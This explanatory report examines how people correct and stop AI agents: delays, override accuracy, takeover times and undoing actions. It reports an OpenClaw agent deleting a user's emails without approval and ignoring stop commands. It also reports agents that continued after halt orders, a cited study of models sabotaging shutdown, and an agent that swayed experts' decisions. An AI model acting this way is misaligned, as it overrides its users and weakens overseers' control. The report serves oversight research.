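In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an OpenClaw agent to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, her request included the words "don't action until I tell you to". The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but this time the agent began deleting emails without asking.

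Yue told the agent several times from her phone to stop, but it continued. "I had to run to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote in a post quoted by Ahmed (2026) in the Fortune article *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*. She stopped the agent by killing the processes on the Mac mini, which was running it.

Yue says her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. When a conversation grows too long for a model to read, the software replaces the older part with a summary. She believes the summary left out her instruction to wait.

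The accounts differ on the damage. Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it attempted to delete them. All the accounts are based on Yue's own posts, which included screenshots of the ignored commands, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*.

A controlled experiment makes the explanation more plausible. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, gave an agent a similar inbox and a similar instruction in 100 sessions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions when sent a message such as "continue". The summary had lost the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) where the instruction survived.

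### Not receiving, not understanding and not obeying

An agent that continues unchanged after a correction may not have received it, may not have understood it, or may have understood it and continued anyway. These cases need different remedies, but a supervisor can't tell them apart just by watching what the agent does.

The agent's failure to follow Yue's original instruction seems to be a case of not receiving it, since the model apparently no longer had it when the deletions began. Repeating the instruction helps. When Wang and colleagues restated it right after compaction, sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. They also built a tool that stores such constraints separately and adds them back after each summary. In tests, it preserved more than 90% of them, while ordinary summaries kept 17% on average.

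The reason Yue's stop commands failed is less clear. OpenClaw holds new messages until the current batch of tool calls has finished, so the commands may have waited while deletions ran. Or the model may have read them and continued deleting. The agent later admitted breaking her instructions, but this doesn't show which happened, because a model can write such an admission by reading the conversation afterwards. A supervisor needs a record of when each message reached the model. The software in *Apodex 1.1* provides one by confirming delivery only after a message has entered the history that the model reads.

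In the Randyland run, the agent had the message but did not understand that it had to change the map as well as the answer. Repeating the message may not help much here. It is better to name what has to change, for example "set the starting point to Randyland and recalculate both routes".

Disobedience is harder to establish because it requires evidence that the agent noticed the instruction. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) measured noticing and stopping separately. Agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were checking a server's health when they received an order to halt. None of 20 agents mentioned the order or stopped when it appeared in a command's output. When it appeared as a message in the conversation, all 20 acknowledged it, but none stopped. They ran two or three more commands and finished the check before mentioning the order.

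An agent can be right to ignore an order in a command's output, because attackers can plant text there too, and an agent that obeyed all of it would be easy to hijack. That reason doesn't justify ignoring an order in the conversation. The result doesn't hold for all models, since Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials even when the order came in a command's output. These are all old models and the samples are small, so the experiment's method is more useful than its rates. Munirathinam also cites a 2025 study by Schlatter and colleagues in which several models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their task.

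If an agent does not obey, the supervisor needs a control that works without the agent's cooperation. Munirathinam added a program that watched for the halt order and ended the agent's loop as soon as the order appeared. The program stopped the agent in all 120 trials across six models. When the model itself decided whether to halt, the agent stopped in only 28 of 120.

Even this kind of control can fail if it stops the agent but not the action already in progress. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a test in which a user pressed the keys for "stop" during a 30-second command. The software immediately reported that it had aborted the run, but in all three trials the command kept running and took full effect. If that command had been deleting emails, the supervisor would have seen a message that the run had stopped while the deletion continued.

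## When do people step in, and are their corrections right?

A stop button only helps if someone decides to press it. People differ widely in how often they step in, and the evidence on their judgement is mixed. Child-welfare staff spotted many of a risk tool's errors, but professional analysts mostly adopted preferences that researchers had randomly assigned to their AI agent. Whether overrides reduce errors overall depends on how often the agent is wrong and how often the supervisor changes a good decision to a bad one.

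### Four styles of supervision

Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University recorded 20 people working with a web-browsing agent (*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, 2026). Each person did 20 tasks, for a total of 400 sessions. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding a return flight from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and each person chose the other ten. Users could pause the agent, act in its place and let it resume.

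On the shared tasks, the agent took 7.1 steps on average and the user took 1.6. On the tasks that users chose themselves, the averages were 6.1 and 0.9. (The paper's overall total of 1,476 human steps would mean almost four per task, so the exact share is uncertain.)

Guo and colleagues described each user with four measures. Frequency is the number of interventions divided by the total number of steps. Intensity is the number of human steps divided by the number of agent steps. Position is how far through the task the human steps came, on average. The handback rate is the share of interventions after which the agent acted again. If the user takes over for steps 6 and 7 of a ten-step task and the agent does the rest, the frequency is 0.1, the intensity is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25, the position is 0.65 and the handback rate is 100%.

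A clustering algorithm used these measures to sort the users into four groups:

| Style | How often the user steps in | When | Who has control afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Seldom | Usually late | The user, who often finishes the task |
| Hands-on | Often, and for many steps | Fairly late | User and agent alternate |
| Hands-off | Almost never | No typical moment | The agent |
| Collaborative | Selectively and briefly | Earlier | The agent |

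The researchers chose the number of groups, and with 20 users the groups average only five people each. A larger sample might divide differently.

Users often stepped in to correct a mistake or to free an agent stuck repeating a useless action. They also stepped in when they discovered a preference they had not stated. For example, some users thought about which brand of toothpaste they wanted only after they saw what the agent was doing. They also intervened when the agent could not operate a drop-down menu or get past a captcha, or when they wanted to prevent an irreversible mistake. Counting every intervention as an agent error would therefore overstate the error rate.

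The timing of interventions is also hard to predict. Guo and colleagues trained models to judge, before each agent action, whether the user would step in. Users let most actions pass, so a program that always predicts "no intervention" is right 85.3% of the time. The best trained model was also right 85.3% of the time, though it identified some of the interventions. The researchers then built an agent that asked for input only when their model predicted an intervention, and users rated it 36.8% higher than the original agent. This is weak evidence, because only 4 of the 20 original users came back to try the new agent, and the other 12 raters had never used the original.

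### What changes with experience

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has data on far more people. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of their sessions with full automatic approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

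Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. According to Anthropic, new users check each action before it runs, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

This explanation is plausible, but others also fit the data. People who reach 750 sessions may have supervised differently from the start. They may also attempt harder tasks, and Anthropic found that users interrupt more often on complex tasks.

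Nor does the interruption rate measure how often users correct the agent. Claude itself sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason:

| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
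| To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about a third of the interruptions clearly supplied a correction or a missing fact, and the data do not show whether the work improved afterwards. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Staff probably stepped in less because the agent needed less help, so the figures do not show that stepping in less improves the work.

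### People and language models in the same role

*AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) bears on whether people who step in only occasionally are too passive. The study gave people and language models the same task of teaching a simulated student, a small language model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) that reasoned through brain teasers. Teachers saw the reasoning 50 characters at a time. After each piece, they could wait or send the student a message, but they could send only one message per puzzle.

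The 25 people in this part of the study stepped in on 74% of puzzles, on average about three quarters of the way through the reasoning. The four language models stepped in on 94%, about a quarter of the way through.

People intervened less often than the models when the student didn't need help, but they also let more failures through. On the 6 of 30 puzzles the student could solve alone, people intervened 37% of the time and the models 72%. Judging from the overall rates, people intervened on about 83% of the puzzles the student would have got wrong, and the models on nearly all of them.

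Another 25 people read the whole line of reasoning before deciding whether to intervene. They still intervened on 40% of the puzzles that the student had solved, whereas the models, which also received a verdict on the answer, never did. But a third of these human messages only praised or confirmed the answer, and would not count as overrides of an agent. Other messages pointed out a faulty step in reasoning that reached a correct answer.

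Across brain teasers, mathematics and code debugging, 25.5% of the models' interventions turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 5.4% turned a right answer into a wrong one. Frequent intervention worked fairly well here because the student got 57% of the problems wrong on its own. If the student had nearly always been right, intervening as often would have put far more correct answers at risk, with far fewer errors to fix.

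A teacher also has a reason to hold back, since a student may learn more by struggling for a while. Most supervisors have no such reason, including the researcher who sees the trip agent about to buy the wrong ticket. So the study shows that people and models behave differently in the same role, but it does not establish how often a supervisor should step in when an agent is spending money.

### The analysts' trial

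People who use agents for skilled work seem to make the important decisions themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people typically make most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most of those about how to do it. But people can still make their decisions by accepting the agent's answer.

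Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (October 2026) presents a randomized trial of this possibility. The full paper, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, describes how 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect, analysed a dataset with a coding agent. They worked with Claude Code for about an hour, according to KIberblick's German report on the trial, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

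The data came from a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members an advisory service. The analysts had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend whether to extend it to all farms or end it. As IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains, the cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3–4%. The board had not defined productivity, however, and the analysts had several other choices to make. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the options:

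| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Changes over time (difference-in-differences) | Levels, adjusted for differences between farms |
| Farms to cover | Enrolled farms | All members |
| Weighting | Every farm equally | By production |
| Recommendation | Extend the service | End the service |

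A competent analyst could defend either option in each row. For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, without falsifying data, and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

On the first four decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Without the agent's influence, the figure would have been about 50%. Analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative.

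The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But the recommendation depended on the estimate, which depended on the earlier decisions. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues found that the coin flips for the first four decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. An analyst could therefore think carefully about the final recommendation and still reach the one predicted by the earlier coin flips.

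KIberblick reports that the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position in 77% of decisions. In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Analysts who had already taken a position still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, compared with about 7% when it agreed. According to IT之家, experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI made no reliable difference.

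Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. None suspected that somebody had set the agent's preferences. Those who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as the other analysts.

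Experts can misjudge what influences their decisions. In an experiment described in The Transmitter, researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed both groups equally, but the students admitted it while the estate agents largely denied it. A supervisor's own account is therefore poor evidence that they approved an AI agent's action independently.

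Neither option in the trial was a mistake, so the trial does not show that analysts fail to notice an agent's mistakes. The agent may have helped where there was a right answer. IT之家 reports serious flaws in 6% of analyses done with the agent and 55% of those done without it, with median times of 65 and 90 minutes respectively. But the comparison group was 11 people who had chosen to work without AI, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), another Chinese report. The two groups may have differed in other ways, and 55% of 11 is only six people.

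The size of the effect may also differ in other settings, because the trial used one task with artificial data, the analysts were new to farming, and the agent was instructed to argue for one side. However, agents have preferences even without such instructions. In a separate check, an agent with no assigned preferences chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If many analysts use the same agent, their reports may agree only because the agent's preferences influenced them all.

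The result complicates the formula for the gate, in which the human's policy πₕ is separate from the agent's policy π. An agent that argues well for its choice can move πₕ towards π before the person decides. If the trip agent explains how much money the Monday flight saves, the researcher may come to prefer that flight and regard the choice as their own.

Herdağdelen and colleagues propose that agents give the strongest argument for each option, or ask for the person's view before offering their own. KIberblick suggests that users write down their preference before prompting the agent. Nobody knows yet how well these measures work, because every agent in the trial argued for one side.

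### Staff who overrode faulty risk scores

An older study, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), is more encouraging about human judgement. It examined a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. From August 2016, a statistical tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports. If the tool put a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or higher, the worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop the case.

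The county later discovered that some of the tool's database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had sometimes seen incorrect scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores workers saw with recalculated ones and found that workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when dropping the case required approval. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* adds that a larger share of the investigations led to services for the family after the tool was introduced.

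The evidence is limited because most of the incorrect scores were close to the correct ones, and the tool was a scoring model from the 2010s, not an agent. The study shows that workers could partly distinguish good recommendations from bad ones, which is a lower standard than getting most of their overrides right.

The call workers had some advantages over the analysts, which may explain the different results. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records, so they had evidence independent of the score. The tool also gave them a number without an argument for it. A wrong score could conflict with something the worker knew, but nothing in the analysts' data could show that either option was wrong. The researcher planning the Lisbon trip is in the same position as the call workers, because the organisers' email is evidence the agent has not seen.

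Other research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review gives less reason for confidence. People sometimes follow a tool even when available information shows it is wrong, which researchers call automation bias. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than the person. Skill does not always protect against automation bias. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled found fewer of the difficult cancers when they used a computer aid.

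People's overrides can also be biased. In one study that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In another, judges tended to discount mistaken sentencing recommendations that were too harsh, but followed ones that were too lenient for violent offences.

### When overriding pays

A supervisor can correct an agent's bad decisions but can also replace good ones with bad ones. Five quantities determine the net effect on errors. The values here are illustrative.

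| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| e | The agent's error rate | 10% or 2% |
| h | The share of the agent's errors that the supervisor catches | 0.6 |
| c | The chance that a correction is right | 0.8 |
| f | The share of the agent's good decisions that the supervisor overrides | 0.05 |
| w | The chance that overriding a good decision spoils it | 0.5 |

A final decision can be wrong because the supervisor missed the agent's error, because the supervisor caught it but chose another wrong action, or because the supervisor spoiled a good decision. Adding the probabilities gives:

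final error rate = e(1 − h) + eh(1 − c) + (1 − e)fw

The supervisor's performance is the same in both columns below, but the result is not:

| Per 1,000 decisions | Agent wrong 10% of the time | Agent wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without a supervisor | 100 | 20 |
| Errors the supervisor misses | 40 | 8 |
| Errors caught but not fixed | 12 | 2.4 |
| Good decisions spoiled | 22.5 | 24.5 |
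| Errors with a supervisor | 74.5 | 34.9 |

The supervisor reduces the first agent's error rate from 10% to 7.45% but raises the second agent's from 2% to 3.49%, because the second agent makes fewer errors to fix and slightly more correct decisions that the supervisor could wrongly change. Of the supervisor's 105 overrides of the first agent, 60 respond to a real error, compared with only 12 of 61 for the second.

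The first two terms of the formula add up to e(1 − hc), so the supervisor removes ehc errors and adds (1 − e)fw. Overriding reduces the number of errors when

ehc > (1 − e)fw, or equivalently e > fw ÷ (fw + hc)

With the example values, the threshold is 0.025 ÷ 0.505, or about 5%. A supervisor whose corrections help now may therefore do harm when overseeing a better agent, unless the supervisor improves too.

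For a reliable agent, catching more errors may not be enough. If the supervisor caught and fixed every error of the second agent but spoiled good decisions at the same rate as before, the final error rate would be 2.45%, which is worse than leaving the agent alone. The supervisor would also have to override fewer good decisions or choose replacements that do less damage. For example, if the researcher pauses a good booking to check a date and then lets it proceed, w is close to zero.

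The five quantities depend on the circumstances, the agent and the task as well as the person. Persuasive arguments from an agent may lower h, and so may fatigue from answering many approval prompts. Having evidence that the agent lacks can raise a person's h and c, though even people who correct robots by hand make imperfect corrections. Some agents and tasks also produce errors that are easier to see, which makes them easier to catch.

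### When some errors cost more than others

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. Let M be the cost of an agent's error that remains and S the cost of a good decision that the supervisor spoils. If a failed correction costs as much as the original error, overriding pays when

ehc × M > (1 − e)fw × S

For the agent with the 2% error rate, this holds when M is more than about 2.6 times S. Suppose the trip agent's errors are mostly unusable tickets that cost 300 euros each, while the researcher's bad overrides mostly lead to hotels that cost an extra 30 euros. Without the researcher's supervision, 1,000 decisions produce 20 errors and a loss of 6,000 euros. With it, there are 34.9 errors, but the loss falls to 3,855 euros, before counting the time that supervision takes.

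The reverse can happen with the agent that is wrong 10% of the time. If its errors cost 30 euros each and the researcher's bad overrides cost 300 each, supervision reduces errors from 100 to 74.5 but raises the loss from 3,000 to 8,310 euros. This could happen if the agent tends to book slightly expensive hotels and the researcher tends to cancel fares that are no longer available an hour later.

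The harm from a mistaken override can also depend on its direction. On the child-welfare hotline, wrongly dropping a case may leave a child in danger, while wrongly opening one puts a family through a needless investigation. Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval only for dropping a high-scoring case. This rule made it harder to wrongly drop a case, the more dangerous mistake, but also harder to spare a family an investigation when the tool had set the score too high.

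## What happens when the correction comes late?

A supervisor can spot a real problem, choose the right correction and still send it too late. The delay runs from the moment the problem becomes visible to the moment the correction changes what the agent does. It has five parts:

delay = noticing + understanding + deciding + transmitting + taking effect

Suppose the organisers of the Lisbon conference postpone it by a week and email the researcher while the trip agent is still booking for the old dates. The researcher sees the email four minutes later, takes 20 seconds to realise that the agent's bookings are now wrong, and takes another 10 seconds to decide to send the new dates rather than stop the run. The message crosses the network in half a second, but the agent reads it only after finishing its current tool calls, 25 seconds later. The total delay is just under five minutes, long enough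 for an agent that acts every 15 seconds to take about 20 more actions. An alert on the researcher's phone could save most of the four minutes, far more than the half second at most that a faster connection could save.

A correction arrives in time only if the delay is shorter than the time left before the action it should prevent. Researchers on automated driving call this remaining time the "time budget". An approval prompt removes the deadline but lengthens the task, especially if other requests are ahead in the queue.

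### How long drivers need to take over

The best measurements come from automated driving, where a person sometimes has to take control back from the car within seconds. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defines takeover time as the time from a request to take over, or a critical event on the road, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. In that time the driver has to perceive the signal, understand it, choose a response and get hands and feet back to the controls.

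The studies reported 520 average times, one for each group of drivers and set of conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 90 metres in 2.72 seconds.

Much of the variation depends on the conditions. The table shows the average differences Zhang and colleagues found between pairs of conditions within the same study.

| Condition | Effect on average takeover time |
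|---|---|
| A long time budget rather than a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand (few studies) | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic on the road (few studies) | +0.49 s |
| A visual task that leaves the hands free | +0.29 s |
| A request to take over, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover rather than the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration rather than a purely visual request (few studies) | −1.41 s |

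The first row shows that drivers take longer to take over when they have more time, so takeover time isn't a fixed human limit. The slowest average was 19.79 seconds, in an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. In highly urgent situations the average was 2.25 seconds. Zhang and colleagues therefore call for research that separates how fast drivers can take over from how fast they choose to. Extra time also seems to help, since an earlier review they cite found better takeovers with longer time budgets. That review considered less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another review judged 10 seconds adequate.

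A time budget set at the average would give many drivers too little time to take over. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, note that individual drivers can take much longer than the mean, and that collisions come from those outliers. Takeover times also vary more between drivers in conditions that slow the average driver, with a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation. In the countdown experiment, the standard deviation was 9.3 seconds.

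Two analyses find that an alert helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The 0.58-second reduction in the table is about a fifth of the overall mean, while *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, which covers 51 studies, puts the reduction at 64.7%.

These times are probably close to the best case for someone supervising an AI agent. In 486 of the 520 averages, the car signaled the driver to take over, so noticing required little more than hearing or seeing the signal. An agent that hasn't detected its own mistake gives no signal, as with the trip agent, which has no information that the conference has moved. Understanding the situation also takes longer when the supervisor has to read through dozens of steps instead of looking at a road. The driving figures are also limited because only 5 of the 129 studies used a real car, and takeover time doesn't measure whether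 the driver then did the right thing.

### Moving and waiting

Transmission delay was the main problem for early research on remote manipulation, in which a person moves a control and a mechanical hand somewhere else copies the movement. In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, Sheridan and Ferrell (1963) measured how the delay affected the time needed for a simple task. In some circumstances, they could use measurements that did not depend on the delay to predict how long the task would take with one.

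Operators turned out to cope in a regular way, which helps explain why prediction works. In a follow-up with both simple and complex tasks, Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most operators adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy without any instruction to do so. They made a movement, stopped until they could see its result, and then made the next one. A simple model of the strategy is

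time with delay = time without delay + number of waits × round-trip delay

For example, a task that takes 30 seconds without a delay and needs 12 waits would take 66 seconds with a 3-second delay. An operator who made movements twice as long would need only 6 waits and finish in 48 seconds, but each movement would go twice as far before anyone could correct it.

An agent that halts for approval also alternates between acting and waiting. If the trip agent halts 12 times and the researcher takes five minutes to answer each time, the waits add an hour. Fewer halts would save time but allow more actions between checks.

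Moving and waiting works only if the situation stays much the same during the wait. A mechanical hand can usually hold still, but a car in traffic has to reach a safe stop before it can wait, and a trading program that pauses may hold shares whose price keeps changing.

### Remote help for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies use this strategy too. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's remote assistants do not watch the cars continuously or steer them. A car that needs information sends a question, a person answers, and the car's software decides whether to use the answer. In the terms used earlier, the agent controls the gate. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. According to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, only a US-based team that handles crashes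 and other safety incidents could move a stopped vehicle.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on an investigation by US Senator Edward J. Markey's office, compares the average one-way transmission delays at seven companies.

| Company | Average delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad | No figure |
| Nuro | 200 ms | No figure |
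| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | No figure |
| Zoox | No figure | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | No figure | No figure |

When a Waymo car in the US sends a question to an assistant abroad, the question and answer together spend about half a second in transit. At 35 mph, the car covers almost 8 metres in that time. The effect of a delay depends on whether the person is driving the car or advising it. The Senate office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote advice. Tesla told the office that its operators can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. At that speed, a car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

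When an operator advises a stationary car, the time they need to look at the scene and answer probably matters more than latency, and the latency figures don't include it. None of the seven companies would disclose how often its operators help the cars. Several did say that if the connection is too slow, the car is designed to bring itself to a safe state, typically by pulling over. A late answer then means a longer wait, provided the car can find a safe place to stop without help.

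### The cars that passed school buses

Stopping to ask a human doesn't help if the human's answer is wrong. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigator, the car sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

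The Senate office suggested that a slow connection might have given the assistant outdated information. The NTSB's report doesn't give the age of the images or how long the assistant took to answer, so this remains possible. But the assistant was in the United States, where Waymo's typical delay is 150 milliseconds, and the car was standing still and could have waited longer. From the known facts, the error looks more like a wrong judgement than a late one. The car had correctly decided to stop, and the human's answer led it to abandon that decision.

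The case also weakens all seven companies' assurance to the Senate office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo's software can reject an answer, but this time it did not. A car that asks for help because its software is uncertain may have little basis for recognising a wrong answer.

Remote assistance cannot explain the whole pattern, because Waymo had already found a fault in the driving software. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, Waymo explained that its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus, then set off again to get out of the way when the software determined that they might be blocking it. A software release in August 2025 had triggered this behaviour by changing how the cars predicted what other road users would do.

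The delay in correcting a fleet's software has stages similar to those in overriding a single journey. The first known incident was on 22 September 2025. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, the company decided on 30 October to release a fix, and the fix reached the last affected car on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known incident. Police or other authorities issued 12 citations for the behaviour between 25 September and 14 November.

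Waymo's update may not have been enough to stop its cars from committing school-bus violations. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the regulator opened a new inquiry on 9 November 2026 and that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had updated every car. The inquiry will examine whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, reports that schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, and that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March.

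### What a late correction costs

Nobody was hurt by the late software fix, and some delays cost nothing at all. The cost depends on what the agent has done in the meantime. Zhai and colleagues, whose work on mid-task revisions came up earlier, sort actions into four classes according to whether anyone can undo them:

| Class | Definition | Example | Cost if the new instruction conflicts with it |
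|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Changes nothing outside the agent | Searching for flights | None |
| Reversible | Another action exactly undoes it | Saving a draft itinerary | Usually small |
| Compensable | Nothing exactly undoes it, but something can make it good | Booking a flight with a cancellation fee | Always above zero |
| Irreversible | Nothing can make it good, or only at a prohibitive cost | Making a payment that nobody will refund | The agent cannot fully meet the new instruction |

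("Idempotent" is narrower here than in the usual programming sense used earlier.)

The adaptation cost of a correction is then

adaptation cost = cost of compensation + cost of discarded work

Once an agent has taken an irreversible action that conflicts with a later correction, such as sending an email, even a better model can't undo it. Zhai and colleagues suggest changing the tools and the order of the work instead, for example by giving tools a cancellation function or leaving irreversible steps until later.

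Zhai and colleagues also propose the reversibility ratio, the share of an agent's available tools that are idempotent or reversible, which a designer can calculate before the run starts. The ratio is only a rough guide because it counts tools rather than actions. If half of an agent's tools are compensable or irreversible, the ratio is 0.5, even if the agent uses its search tool 40 times and its payment tool once. They nevertheless use the ratio to derive a minimum number of problematic actions in a run, which doesn't follow unless the agent uses its tools about equally often. Even then, an action is a problem only if it conflicts with the correction.

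### A change of date after step 4, 8 or 10

Suppose the trip agent takes the following ten steps, and news of the postponement reaches it partway through. This time the airline will cancel the flight for a fee.

| Step | Action | Class | Does it fit the new date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the researcher's travel preferences | Idempotent | Yes |
| 2 | Search for flights | Idempotent | No |
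| 3 | Save a draft itinerary | Reversible | No |
| 4 | Enter the trip in the calendar | Reversible | No |
| 5 | Book the flight (60 euros to cancel) | Compensable | No |
| 6 | Search for hotels | Idempotent | Partly |
| 7 | Register for the conference (40 euros to cancel) | Compensable | Yes |
| 8 | Save a map of the venue | Reversible | Yes |
| 9 | Compare hotel prices | Idempotent | No |
| 10 | Pay 200 euros for the hotel, with no refund | Irreversible | No |

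Under Zhai and colleagues' rule, when a correction arrives, the software goes through the completed actions in order, and a language model judges whether each compensable or irreversible one still fits. The software then undoes or compensates everything from the first conflicting action onwards, cuts the agent's history back to just before that conflicting action, and has the agent plan the rest again.

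If the new date arrives after step 4, no irreversible action conflicts with it, so the rule rolls nothing back and the change costs no money. The rule ignores reversible actions when it looks for conflicts, so the agent still has to correct the itinerary and the calendar while it replans. Otherwise, the old dates would stay in the calendar.

When the correction comes after step 8, the flight is the earliest booking that conflicts with the new date, so the software rolls back to the end of step 4. It cancels the flight for 60 euros. It also deletes the map and cancels the registration for 40 euros, although both still fit the new date. If each of the four discarded steps costs 1 euro in computing and waiting, the adaptation cost is 60 + 40 + 4 = 104 euros.

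After step 10, the rollback point is the same, but the 200 euros for the hotel are lost as well. Under the theory's strict terms, the agent can no longer fully meet the new instruction, but the researcher can pay for a second booking if the 1,500-euro budget allows it. Whether an action counts as compensable or irreversible therefore depends partly on how much the supervisor is willing to spend.

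The table compares the rule with a full restart and with undoing only the actions that conflict. It leaves out the work of updating the searches, the itinerary and the calendar, which the agent has to do in any case.

| New date arrives after | Full restart | Earliest-conflict rule | Undoing only the conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 4 | 0 euros, 4 steps discarded | 0 euros, 0 steps | 0 euros, 0 steps |
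| Step 8 | 100 euros, 8 steps | 100 euros, 4 steps | 60 euros, 1 step |
| Step 10 | 300 euros, 10 steps | 300 euros, 6 steps | 260 euros, 2 steps |

The cost of lateness rises in jumps. A correction that comes a second after the flight booking instead of a second before it costs 60 euros more, while one that comes ten minutes late during the hotel search may cost nothing extra. If the software undoes only the conflicts, the expected loss is

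expected loss = sum of (cost of each conflicting action × probability that the delay exceeds the time left before it)

Suppose the postponement email arrives one minute before the agent books the flight and six minutes before it pays for the hotel. If the researcher's corrections take longer than one minute 80% of the time and longer than six minutes 30% of the time, the expected loss is 0.8 × 60 + 0.3 × 200 = 108 euros. If a phone alert reduced these probabilities to 40% and 5%, the expected loss would fall to 34 euros. The hotel accounts for more than half of the original expected loss, even though the researcher usually stops that payment in time.

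### Is the rule really the cheapest?

Zhai and colleagues prove that their rule minimises the adaptation cost under three assumptions. The first is that a shortened run fits the new instruction if and only if all its compensable and irreversible actions do. The other two are that rolling back further never reduces the compensation cost or the amount of discarded work.

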